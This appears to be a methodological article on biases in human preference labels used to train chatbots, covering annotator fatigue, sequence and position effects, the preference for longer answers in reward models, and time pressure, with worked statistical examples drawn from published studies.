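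The 66% figure counters the idea that everyone tires, but the labels "learning" and "fatigue" for the rest need caution. The model counts any difference between the early and middle phases as learning and any difference between the middle and late phases as fatigue, and the estimates don't fit those names well. In a version where only the scale could change, the people who changed had a scale more than 30 times as large in both the early and late phases as in the middle phase. This means they became far more predictable at the end, when fatigue should have made them less predictable.

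The "learning and fatigue" class may also contain people whose tastes did not change. Its members cared much more about cost in both the early and the late phase, which together make up 12 of the 16 tasks. The model gives everyone else a single weight for cost and has no class for people who are highly sensitive to cost throughout. Such a person would fit best in the "learning and fatigue" class, even though her tastes differ from other respondents' and stay the same over the session.

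### Tweets in a fixed order

Text annotation for AI has also produced some evidence, though from rating single items rather than choosing between pairs. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 44,550 annotations by 908 people in the United States. Each person judged whether each tweet in a batch of 50 contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language.

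Annotators became less likely to label tweets hateful or offensive as the batch went on. Between the first tweet and the fiftieth, the probability fell by 2.8 percentage points for hateful and 4.5 points for offensive. Beck and colleagues had randomly assigned tweets to batches and to positions within them, so the tweets at the end should have been no milder on average than those at the start.

A rising threshold fits this pattern better than a lower scale alone. By the end, annotators needed a worse tweet before they said yes. If tired annotators had only answered more randomly, both shares would have moved toward 50%. The share of offensive labels did, falling from near 60%, but the share of hate speech labels started near 30% and fell further. The earlier items may have got annotators used to bad language, or annotators may have fallen back on "no" as the easy answer.

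Beck and colleagues lean toward fatigue or boredom as the explanation but say they can't test the cause with their data. They used five versions of the task, and the decline was significant in only five of the ten combinations of version and label, which didn't follow any pattern their theories would predict. In one version, both questions shared a screen, so annotators clicked through 50 screens instead of 100, yet the decline was about the same.

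The drift is also hard to see in the labels. About 15 people labelled each batch, and all of them saw its tweets in the same order. If they had all become more lenient by the fiftieth tweet, they would agree on a more lenient verdict for it. Disagreement between annotators can't reveal such a drift, and a model trained on the labels would learn that the tweet is milder than it is. If each annotator had seen the tweets in a separate random order, the drift would have been spread over all the tweets and shown up partly as disagreement.

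The shared order also weakens the statistical evidence. The reported standard errors match those obtained by treating all 44,550 annotations as independent. But there are only 3,000 tweets, and if some unusually offensive ones landed near the start by chance, the labels from all of their annotators would reflect that. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula in which such clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where n is the number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With 15 labels per tweet and a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, the standard errors would be about 2.8 times as large. The decline in offensive labels would then be borderline significant, and the decline in hate speech labels would not be significant. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomisation might explain the slopes.

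A shift in a threshold of this kind would have little effect on a pairwise comparison. An annotator who has become harder to offend applies the same standard to both answers, so the difference between them may not change. A loss of attention, a growing habit of clicking one side, or less weight on offensiveness compared with other qualities could still affect the comparison.

### Strain as a hypothesis

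Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators who work for long periods under distressing conditions come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and postpone practical advice. Ordinary fatigue, if it lowers the scale and so makes choices noisier, would push choice probabilities toward 50% on every topic. Their hypothesis predicts a shift toward comforting answers that is strongest for prompts about trauma or loneliness and near zero for neutral questions.

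They have no measurements yet. Their evidence for strain comes mostly from content moderation, where workers screen violent and abusive material, and they write that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. The rise from 50% to 53% in their illustration would occur, for example, if strain affected 20% of annotations and raised the probability of each of those choices by 15 percentage points.

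Their most direct prediction is that an annotator's preference for validating answers grows as she sees more disturbing material. Testing it requires records of what each annotator saw and when, which AI companies and their contractors hold. A trend over time in those records would not be enough to support the prediction, because the mix of prompts, the chatbots and the instructions may also have changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would lose support if annotators' choices stayed stable after an analyst accounted for these changes.

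Outsiders can carry out only the proposed audit, which examines chatbots instead of annotators. To test whether such features can be measured reliably, a planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of one open model, taken from successive stages of its training, and measure how quickly and how strongly the answers validate the user's feelings. Differences between the versions could also come from their training data or objectives, so they would not show that strain had affected annotators' choices.

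## The influence of earlier items

Beck and colleagues could not tell whether tiredness or the earlier tweets had made annotators more lenient. Fatigue depends on how many items an annotator has seen, while a sequence effect depends on what those items were or how she answered them. Fifty harmless tweets would tire her about as much as fifty vile ones, but only the vile ones could desensitize her.

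An annotator who sees a mediocre translation just after a terrible one may rate it lower than she otherwise would because the bad impression carries over (assimilation), or higher because it looks good by comparison (contrast). Whatever the quality of the items, she may also repeat her previous answer out of habit, or switch because three "yes" answers in a row feel like too many. Anchoring on the first items lasts longer, because she judges everything afterwards by the standard they set.

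Contrast, like a change in threshold, should largely cancel out when she compares two answers, but only if she gives both slots equal weight. In Hellström and colleagues' model, with the weights used earlier (0.6 for the first slot and 1 for the second), a previous pair that raises her reference level by 1 shifts the log odds by 0.4 toward the first answer. The previous pair can also change what she looks for. After finding a factual error in one answer, she may check the next two more closely for errors.

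### A lagged term in the logit model

The easiest sequence effect to model is a habit of repeating or avoiding the last slot. Let y be +1 if the annotator picked the first slot in the previous pair and −1 if she picked the second. As before, z is +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second. Then

log odds of A = s × d + g × z + h × z × y

The last term is lagged, meaning that it uses her previous answer. A positive h means she tends to pick the same slot again, and a negative h means she tends to switch.

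An annotator with s × d = 1.5, no position effect and h = −0.5 picks A 73.1% of the time when A is in the slot she has just picked and 88.1% when it is in the other slot. If the software randomises the slots, each case comes up half the time, so she picks A 80.6% of the time overall, and the estimated log odds are 1.42 instead of 1.5. With h = 1 or h = −1, the estimate is 1.23, the same as with a position effect of 1.

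Repeated pairs reveal a position effect but not this one, because the slot she picked just before the first showing is unrelated to the slot she picked just before the second. With h = 1, she agrees with herself 64.9% of the time on both same-order and swapped repeats, so an analyst with both kinds would still attribute the disagreement to random noise. To find the effect, the analyst needs to know which slot she picked in the preceding pair.

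A fixed sequence does more damage. Suppose every annotator sees the same pairs in the same order and the same slots. In pair 6 the first answer is clearly better, and 90% of annotators pick it. In pair 7 the answers are equally good, with A in the first slot. If h is −0.5 for everyone, A gets only 40.2% of the picks, and B seems better no matter how many people judge the pair. Randomising the slots separately for each annotator would remove this bias. If the bias comes from the content of pair 6, for example because a factual error makes everyone more wary, the order of the pairs has to differ between annotators too.

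### Sequence effects in crowdsourced labels

Fixed sequences have been common in language research. Researchers shuffle the items once to make up a batch, then give the same batch to several crowdworkers. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for sequence effects in datasets collected this way. Their abstract counts three datasets, but they report four tasks. For each, they fitted the model

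current label = β0 + β1 × previous label + β2 × expert label + error

using the logistic version for yes-or-no labels. If annotators respond only to the current item, β1 should be zero. A positive β1 suggests assimilation or anchoring, and a negative one suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical answers makes a different one more likely.

| Task | Items per batch | β1 for the more accurate annotators |
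|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 20 | −0.169 |
| Decide which of two events happened first | 10 | −0.567 |
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 10 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Rate how well a translation keeps the meaning | 100 | +0.030 |

The first two numbers are in log odds and the last two are not, so the first pair can't be compared in size with the second. The event task is the closest to a pairwise comparison. Its coefficient means that an annotator who would give a certain answer 50% of the time after giving the opposite answer would give it only 36% of the time after giving that same answer. For the sentence task, the figure is 46%.

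Neither coefficient was significant when all annotators were included, and the one for events was positive (0.198), although the text describes both as negative. The negative effects became significant only after Mathur and colleagues removed people who gave every item the same label. Such people repeat their labels perfectly without being influenced by anything they read. For the headlines, Mathur and colleagues suggest that the effect may have disappeared because annotators made six other ratings between one rating of an emotion and the next.

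The translation ratings showed assimilation. The effect was weak among reliable annotators and much stronger, at 0.192, among those whose work the original researchers had rejected. In the reliable group it faded within a batch, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues think these annotators were still calibrating their use of the 100-point scale at the start. If tired people leaned more on their last answer, tiredness would have made the effect grow within a batch.

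The coefficient of 0.030 probably understates the effect. There were no expert ratings for the translations, so the control was the average rating from at least 15 reliable annotators. They had all seen the translations in the same order, so the average already included any influence of that order that they shared. In a simpler comparison, translations that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly rated one, whereas a coefficient of 0.030 would predict about 0.07. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because there were only twelve batches and good translations may have happened to follow good ones. Averaging 15 annotators reduced the gap only to 0.12, and it could hardly have removed an effect of the order, since they all judged the same sequence.

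Mathur and colleagues expect comparisons between translation systems to suffer little, since each system's output appears at random places in many sequences. But the scores of individual translations remain biased, which matters to anyone who trains a model on them. Someone could also inflate a system's score by always placing its output after good translations.

Their remedy is to give each annotator a separate random order, so that sequence effects become independent noise and the average over annotators is unbiased. This works for numerical ratings, whereas for pairwise choices it removes the bias toward particular items but leaves the attenuation, as randomising the slots does with a position effect.

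### Position and precedent in choice surveys

Economists who run choice surveys distinguish position-dependent effects, which come from a question's place in the sequence, from precedent-dependent effects, which come from the particular questions before it. In *Task independence in stated preference studies*, Day, Bateman and colleagues (2009) count learning and fatigue as position-dependent, and starting points, strategic answers and reference pricing as precedent-dependent. In reference pricing, people judge a price against those they have already seen, so a water-quality plan that costs $40 a year may seem cheap after one that costs $80 and expensive after one that costs $10.

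Day and Pinto Prades, in *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments*, found that the particular order of the questions affected answers, whereas earlier research had concentrated on each question's position. Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012), in *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, then tested for effects of both order and position in a large survey about improvements to tap water. They examined people's preferences and the randomness of their answers, and found robust evidence of ordering effects. Some respondents saw all the questions before answering any. This changed the pattern of order effects in their preferences but did not remove them, which suggests that surprise at each new price was not the only cause.

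The two kinds of effect can occur together. In *Attention and Novelty* (Belton and Sugden, 2018), participants received three mugs and three chocolate bars, one at a time, and made choices that revealed the lowest price they would accept for each. Prices fell most sharply after the first task, which is an effect of position. Participants also asked more for the type of good they had encountered first, which is an effect of precedent. An analyst who modeled only a single trend over the session would have missed the effect of precedent.

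Discarding answers to the first few pairs removes those given while annotators are still learning the task, but the pairs may still set a precedent for later answers. *Learning how to choose* raises this concern about choice surveys, where a practice question may become a starting point that biases later answers about price. Giving annotators different practice pairs would at least keep them from all starting at the same point.

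### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), an arbitrary starting price changed how much students would pay for products but rarely changed which product they valued more. The study asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

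In another experiment, 132 people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. Ariely and colleagues first asked some of them whether they would do it for 10 cents and others whether they would do it for 50. The 10-cent group then asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. The gap between the groups had not closed after nine rounds, with repeated chances to hear the noise.

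The first anchor also outweighed later ones. Ariely and colleagues gave 44 students three different noises, with starting questions of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third noise, the students who had started at 90 cents had just answered a question about 10 cents, but they still asked for more than the students who had started at 10 cents (63 cents against 45). A model that contains only the previous item would therefore predict the wrong direction of influence.

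Such a person passes every reliability check described so far, because she gives similar answers when a question is repeated and her choices are transitive. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembers all her earlier choices and stays consistent with them would never violate transitivity, even if the first choice was arbitrary. Agreement between people can also reflect an arbitrary starting point. In auctions that Ariely and colleagues ran with small groups, bids converged within each group but remained different between groups that had started from different anchors. Annotators who see one another's labels could settle on a shared standard in the same way.

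It is less clear how much of this carries over to pairwise choices. When Ariely and colleagues asked people to rank the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus, the anchor made no significant difference. A shift that makes everything seem more valuable cancels out in a comparison. An anchor would matter if it changed how much of one quality an annotator would trade for another. If the more thorough response is better in the first pairs, an annotator may decide that an extra detail is worth an extra paragraph and apply that rule consistently for the rest of the session. This is a conjecture. Belton and Sugden note that anchors affect valuations most reliably when they look like plausible prices. Early examples in a labelling project similarly look like plausible guides to what the developer wants.

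### How much sensitivity is lost

The best measurements of how earlier trials affect later ones come from perception experiments. *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions* (Fründ, Wichmann and Macke, 2014) analysed 187,051 trials by 22 observers, who had to detect faint tones or say where or when a faint visual target appeared. The analysis added the responses and correct answers from the previous seven trials to a logistic model, which can separate the influence of past responses from that of past stimuli.

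History had a significant effect in 19 of the 22 observers. On hard trials, where observers were right 55% to 75% of the time, history alone predicted 56.5% of responses, compared with 64.8% for the stimulus alone and 65.5% for both. Observers who compared brightness tended to switch responses, while those who listened for tones tended to repeat them. Many observers who learned after each trial whether they had been right changed their behaviour mainly after errors. Pooling such observers could bring the average effect close to zero.

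Ignoring all this lowered the estimated sensitivity by only 3.0% on average. Fründ and colleagues explain why with an approximation. If the influence of history has a standard deviation of σ in log odds, the slope of the response curve falls by a fraction of about

σ² × π/16

which is close to the formula for omitted variables given earlier. At σ = 0.3 the loss is 1.8% (the article prints 1.18%, apparently a slip), and at σ = 1 it is about 20%. Because the loss depends on the square, a moderate influence can change many individual answers while hardly affecting the overall estimate.

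Their results also support adding a term for history instead of letting the scale vary, because in 35 of 44 comparisons the previous trial moved the response curve sideways more than it changed its slope. The 3% may not apply to chatbot answers. The observers were experienced and worked in controlled conditions, and Fründ and colleagues regard their estimates as a probable lower bound. An annotator reading long texts also has more to carry over from one pair to the next. But if σ is no larger than in these experiments, sequence effects will cause much less attenuation than a position effect of 1.

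### Telling a sequence effect from a slot preference or slow drift

Successive answers can be related even if neither influences the other. Suppose half the annotators pick the first slot 70% of the time and the other half pick it 30% of the time, with every answer independent of the last. In the pooled data, an annotator picks the first slot 58% of the time after a first-slot pick and 42% of the time after a second-slot pick. This difference arises only because the first-slot picks come mostly from people who favour that slot, even though it looks like repetition.

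A separate intercept for each annotator, which amounts to a separate g, removes this confusion, but in short sequences it makes annotators seem to switch slots more than they do. If an annotator flips a coin each time and picks the first slot in five out of ten pairs, then for any one of those five picks, only four of the other nine are first-slot picks. Her chance of picking the first slot therefore seems to be 44% after a first-slot pick and 56% after a second-slot pick, a difference of −0.45 in log odds. With the same even split, the difference is −0.21 for twenty pairs and −0.02 for two hundred.

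Mathur and colleagues controlled for each annotator's overall share of "true" labels, excluding the label they were predicting, which should prevent this artefact. Still, their coefficients of −0.567 for batches of ten and −0.169 for batches of twenty are close to what the artefact would produce. A permutation test could check whether this is a coincidence, as it may be.

In a permutation test, the analyst shuffles the order of an annotator's trials many times, keeping each answer with its item, and refits the model each time. Fründ and colleagues did this 2,000 times per dataset and counted an effect as significant if it exceeded 95% of the shuffled results. Shuffling within each annotator preserves her slot preference and her totals, so the shuffled data also contain that preference and the short-sequence artefact, and only an effect that depends on order can stand out from them.

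Slow drift also creates a pattern in the order of an annotator's picks. Suppose an annotator judges equally good answers with g = 1 in the first half of a session and g = −1 in the second. She picks the first slot about half the time overall, so fitting her a single intercept changes nothing. But 61% of her first-slot picks follow another first-slot pick. Shuffling the whole session removes both the drift and any real sequence effect, so a significant result doesn't distinguish between them. Fründ and colleagues interpret the repeated responses in the tone experiment as slow fluctuations in the observers.

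To separate the influence of earlier items from drift, an analyst can shuffle only within short blocks, say twenty consecutive pairs, which keeps most of the drift in the shuffled data. Another method relies on answers being assigned to slots at random, so that whether the better answer in the previous pair was on the left is unrelated to the annotator's mood or tiredness. If she is more likely to pick the left slot after a pair whose better answer was on the left, drift cannot be the reason. The analyst can use other annotators' picks to decide which answer was better, but needs a record of the slots and the order of the pairs.

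## Length of the responses

Length cannot be randomly assigned to an answer the way screen position can. Longer answers also contain more content, so an annotator who picks the longer one may be choosing it for what the extra words say.

To add length to the logit choice model, let L be how much longer A is than B (negative if A is shorter), and let r be the weight that the annotator gives to length. Then

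log odds of A = s × d + r × L

The new term resembles the position effect, g × z, except that L keeps its sign when the answers swap places. Suppose s × d is again 1.5 and A's extra length adds 1. The annotator then picks A 92.4% of the time, whichever side of the screen it appears on. She agrees with herself on 86.0% of repeats, whether or not the order is swapped, compared with 70.2% if length had no influence on her.

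An annotator who always picks the longer answer chooses consistently. Her choices are also transitive, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. She would pass every consistency check described so far even if she had not read the answers.

Mikhailov and colleagues used AI judges' verdicts on answers shown in both orders and found that ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more often than human annotators did.

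### Three reasons to pick the longer answer

The longer answer may contain more useful information. In the sore-knee example, A is twice as long as B, and the extra text might list the symptoms that call for a doctor. An annotator who picks A for that list is not making an error. The list's value belongs in d, and length is only correlated with it.

An annotator may also use length as a shortcut, assuming that someone who writes more probably knows more. If longer answers are usually better, the rule saves her time and is often right. She errs only on the pairs where it fails, but those pairs matter a great deal in RLHF because a chatbot trained on her choices can learn to pad its answers, which makes the shortcut fail more and more often.

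The third possibility is that she did not read to the end. This doesn't favour either answer if she judges both by their openings. It favours the longer one only if she gives credit for text she hasn't read, which is an extreme form of the shortcut. Not reading to the end is also the clearest error of the three, because the unread part could contain a mistake that would have changed her mind.

An annotator could pick the longer answer once for any of the three reasons, but rewriting the answer can separate them. Padding that adds no content should not attract an annotator who wants useful information, but may attract one who uses length as a shortcut. A serious mistake in the last paragraph should put off anyone who reads that far.

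### Noise, disagreement or preference

An analyst who leaves length out of the model will misread its effect in one of three ways, depending on how length relates to content. The table uses pairs in which one answer is better by s × d = 1.5 and the two answers differ in length by one unit.

| Length and content | Share of picks that go to the better answer | Estimated log odds | Agreement on repeats, in any order | What it looks like |
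|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better answer is longer in half of the pairs (r = 1) | 77.3% | 1.23 | 69.5% | Noise |
| The better answer is always longer, and annotators weigh length differently (r = 1 and r = −1) | 92.4% and 62.2% | 2.5 and 0.5 | 86.0% and 53.0% | Different tastes in content |
| The better answer is always longer (r = 1 for everyone) | 92.4% | 2.5 | 86.0% | A strong preference for quality |

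In the first row, the attenuation is the same as with a position effect of 1 and random order. If the lost predictability were pure chance, a 77.3% share would imply 64.9% agreement on repeated pairs, but the annotator agrees with herself on 69.5% of them. Something about the individual pairs therefore affects her choices, though we can't tell from these figures whether it is length.

In the second row, both annotators value the content equally, but one likes long answers and the other likes short ones. An analyst would conclude that the first annotator cares five times as much about the difference in quality. If length had varied independently of content, as in the first row, both annotators would have had estimates of 1.23, and their opposite preferences about length would have looked like noise.

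The third row is the hardest to correct. When the better answer is always longer by the same amount, it is impossible to tell from the choices alone how much of the 2.5 comes from quality and how much from length.

Length raises an annotator's agreement with herself most when the two responses are close in content. With s × d = 0.5, an annotator who ignores length agrees with herself 53.0% of the time. If length adds 1 to that value or subtracts 1 from it, depending on the pair, her agreement averages 61.6%. A project that keeps only its most consistent annotators may therefore be selecting those who judge by length.

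A reward model takes the whole text of a response as input, so it can infer the response's length and use it in the score even if the developer never enters length as a variable.

### From a small lean to much longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence of how closely preference labels can follow length. Always picking the longer answer matched 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, a dataset of people's choices between long answers to open-ended questions. It matched 59.6% in a dataset based on votes for answers to technical questions, and 63.1% in one with machine-generated preferences.

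The 55.7% lean toward longer answers is modest, but the scores of the reward model trained on the WebGPT labels followed length much more closely. Among eight answers to the same question, the scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Reinforcement learning with this reward model then increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

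They also trained a chatbot with a reward that depended only on length. Language models standing in for human annotators preferred its answers to those of the untrained version 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained with the learned reward model. These simulated annotators may also have had a length bias. But the chatbot trained on length beat a simple method that picked the longest of eight answers, even though that method's answers were longer, so the length reward seems to have improved something besides length.

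Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most pairs and was confident mainly about those where length predicted the label. This helps explain how a small length bias in people's choices can become a strong one in a reward model.

### What people reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured the length effect in PRISM, where participants rated up to four answers to the same request on a scale up to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher when the request, the chatbot, the slot and eleven other text features were held constant. No other feature had as large a weight. Lists and headings raised the score by 1.93 points, and phrases of refusal or disclaimer lowered it by 2.14.

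Participants also described longer answers as more factual and informative. They were hardly more likely to describe answers this way when the answers had more numbers and names per hundred words. This is weak evidence that participants used length as a shortcut for judging content, because a count of numbers and names is a crude measure of information, and a longer answer with the same density does contain more information.

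Other results suggest that some of the length weight reflects taste. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The average weight was 0.23, and stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. The data are not enough to identify these people, because half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, and estimates from one half of each person's conversations barely correlated with estimates from the other half.

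The effect was larger for long requests and controversial topics. It was only 1.84 points later in the conversations, when participants rated two answers from the same chatbot. All of these figures are associations, and longer answers may also have been better in ways that the twelve features do not measure.

The same caution applies to *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of chatbot answers to clinical questions. It found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones and called this a verbosity bias. Any of the three explanations would account for a difference in average length, so the stronger part of its case is that people's preferences were negatively associated with separate safety ratings.

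### Making people listen to the end

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) describes an experiment that bears on whether unread text is the cause. In it, 94 people rated pairs of answers to 100 PRISM requests, some as text and others as recordings in a synthetic voice. Listeners could not skip ahead the first time they played a recording.

One standard deviation of extra length added 4.92 points out of 100 for readers and 3.52 for listeners. About 70% of the length effect therefore remained under forced playback, which suggests that unread endings don't fully explain it, although people can let a recording play without paying attention. The other 30% could be due to skimming or to some other difference between reading and listening, such as the tedium of a long recording. The gap between the two groups is only just significant (p = 0.045).

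### Same length, different content

Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, had a language model expand short descriptions of photographs in two ways, either padding a single human caption or combining the details from five captions. Thirty participants each saw 30 images and picked the description they would want if they couldn't see the image. When the two kinds were matched for length, participants clearly preferred the more informative descriptions, which combined five captions.

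Content therefore matters when annotators can't choose by length. But the instructions had warned participants that a long description may contain less information than a short one, because annotators often use length as a shortcut. The experiment shows that people can recognise padding when told to look for it. Most labelling projects would need to give the same warning before relying on this result.

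### Reversing which answer is longer

The largest effect comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers compared legal documents written by a language model that was told to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers preferred the document written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time, but that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, almost exactly as in the third row of the table.

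To separate the two, Yang and colleagues had the model write the weaker document again, this time making it longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter before. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these new pairs. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original pairs, a drop of 26.7 points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1).

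Length was clearly correlated with something the lawyers rewarded, but the new documents may have contained more useful analysis as well as more words. In addition, no group in the follow-up judged the original pairs again, so a general change in the lawyers' standards between the two occasions could account for some of the drop.

The lawyers probably didn't read all of the text. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, enough to read about 480 words at 250 words a minute, but in half of the comparisons one document was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. Each document appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers didn't need to start afresh each time.

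### A worked adjustment

The lawyers' two results are enough to estimate a length effect in the same way as two slot orders identify a position effect. A choice share of 70.3% corresponds to log odds of 0.86, and 43.7% to −0.25. If reversing the length difference only changes the sign of r × L, then

s × d = (0.86 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.30

r × L = (0.86 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.56

If the documents were the same length, the log odds of choosing the excellent one would be 0.30, and the lawyers would choose it 57.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues do the calculation in percentages and get 57.0%. By their figures, length accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 percentage points by which the excellent documents' original share of choices exceeded 50%, or about 66%. The confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

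The calculation assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed only length. If the new documents were also more thorough, r × L includes the value of that thoroughness, and the estimated quality difference is too small. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the 66% as the share associated with length and do not claim that all of it is bias.

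Regression adjustment is meant to reach the same result without new documents. The analyst adds r × L to the choice model, estimates r from pairs that differ in length, and predicts each choice with L set to zero. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval (2024), a chatbot benchmark with an AI judge, uses this kind of adjustment. The style control on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by public votes, does too, and it also adjusts for formatting.

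Adjusting for length with a regression works only if the data include enough pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one. The lawyers' original comparisons had almost none, so a regression could have estimated the effect of length only from variation in the size of the gap. Lawyers preferred the better document in 64.0% of the comparisons with the smallest gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest. A regression would probably have put the win rate at equal length close to 64% and shown almost no effect of length. With the rewritten documents, the rate was 57%, though for a somewhat different set of pairs. If people respond mostly to which text is longer and not to how much longer it is, a regression term that grows steadily with the number of extra words also models the effect incorrectly.

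### Matching, balancing and padding

Comparing only answers of similar length makes L close to zero, so the analyst needs no assumption about r. However, the matched pairs may be unusual. If one chatbot normally writes twice as much as another, the few pairs of equal length will include the first chatbot's shortest answers and the second's longest.

Singhal and colleagues tried a weaker remedy, balancing. For each size of length gap, they dropped pairs from the training data until longer and shorter answers won equally often. In WebGPT, this removes at least 11% of the pairs. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, below the 55.7% from always picking the longer answer. Balancing worked much better for the technical questions. The chatbot trained on that data wrote shorter answers than it had before training,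 and the simulated annotators preferred its answers to the standard version's 57% of the time.

Balancing on the outcome can also create a bias the annotators never had. Suppose they ignore length, s × d is 1.5 in favour of the better answer, and the better answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. The longer answer then wins 69.1% of the time. The developer has to drop more than half of the pairs that the longer answer won to reach an even split. In the remaining data, the better answer wins 66.8% of the time when it is longer and 90.9% when it is shorter. A reward model that fits these shares learns a penalty of 0.80 in log odds for being the longer answer.

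Some current reward models seem to have such a penalty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics, where a solution can be made longer without becoming more or less correct. A language model expanded correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to a wrong one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the expanded version.

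All five models failed this test. An older one scored the padded solutions higher, while several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes by enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long right one. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot. To correct the bias, they find the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates padded from concise solutions, then remove that component before the model computes the score. This reduced the bias both for and against long answers without lowering accuracy.

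Experiments with padding assume that the rewriting leaves the content unchanged. Kapur and colleagues checked this with an automatic measure of how well a caption identifies its image among 5,000. The padded captions had an average rank of 34 and the originals 27, where lower is better, so the padding may have blurred the content slightly. The measure may also have favoured the originals because its training data probably included them. People may also dislike padded text because it is tedious. An experiment with padding therefore measures the effect of empty words, which could be much smaller than the effect of length in answers where the extra words usually add information.

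### When the extra words are worth having

One objection to all these adjustments is that they also remove value. If A is longer because it lists the symptoms that call for a doctor, the regression subtracts the average effect of that many words, including the effect of the useful content they usually carry. The adjusted score then describes a comparison between two hypothetical answers of equal length. It doesn't specify what A would have omitted to match B's length, which might have been the list of symptoms.

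Defenders of adjusting for length can reply that the raw and adjusted shares measure different things. The raw share measures how often people choose an answer as written, and the adjusted share measures how much of that preference a rival could not gain just by writing more. The adjusted share matters for a leaderboard because a developer can make a chatbot wordier without making it better, and a ranking by raw shares would reward that. The adjusted score still gives credit to an answer whose extra words improve it more than extra words do on average.

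The reply is convincing for rankings but less so for training, because a chatbot should write a long answer when the user needs one. Chen and colleagues' software detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and requests for shorter ones from only 7%. A reward model with no length preference would ignore what many of these people wanted, and the models that Fein and colleagues tested show that penalizing length can do harm.

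Reporting both numbers avoids having to choose between them. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports people's preferences with and without length as a covariate, in an experiment where personalised fine-tuning added about 300 characters to answers of about 880. For the lawyers, the two numbers are 70.3% and about 57%. If only part of the effect of length on their choices was legitimate, the advantage that the excellent documents deserved lies between these numbers.

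A separate measure of content would narrow that range. Kapur and colleagues asked a second group which description contained more information. These judgments predicted the first group's preferences even after the analysis accounted for length. When the model includes a measure like this, the length weight is no longer a proxy for information, so adjusting for length removes less of the preference that came from the longer answer's content.

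## Time pressure and response time

An annotator can pick the longer answer or the first one without reading both carefully, so she may rely more on length or position when she has little time. Time pressure can also make her choices more random, because she misses things in both answers. It can also change her preferences, because some qualities take longer to notice than others, such as a factual error that she may find only on a careful read, compared with a friendly tone that is obvious from the first line.

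Any of these effects can produce the same choice share. Suppose A is more accurate, B is friendlier, and an annotator picks A 81.8% of the time without a timer (s × d = 1.5) and 70% of the time with one.

| What the timer changes | How A's share falls to 70% | What else would change |
|---|---|---|
| More random choice | The scale falls by 44% | The shares for all pairs move toward 50% |
| Changed preference | Accuracy adds 0.65 less to A's log odds | Pairs that differ only in tone stay the same |
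| Simpler rule | She picks the first answer without comparing on 37% of occasions | Same-order repeats agree more often than swapped ones, by 13.7 points |

Time pressure can make an annotator seem more certain than she would without a timer, rather than noisier. If her simple rule were to pick the longer answer, and A were longer, A's share of her choices would rise to 88.5%.

### Gambles against the clock

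Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, compared the three explanations in choices between gambles. In their first experiment, 43 current and former students saw the same 120 pairs twice, once with a 30-second limit per choice and once with a 2-second limit. They chose the riskier gamble 36% of the time with the 30-second limit and 40% with the 2-second limit. Time pressure may have made them more willing to take risks, or it may have made their choices more random, which would also move 36% toward 50%.

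To separate the two, Olschewski and Rieskamp modeled each gamble's utility as its expected value plus β times its standard deviation, where a negative β means the person dislikes risk. They estimated β together with θ, the size of the random error, which is inversely related to the scale. Under time pressure, θ rose from 0.15 to 0.32, so the scale fell by more than half, while β showed no credible change.

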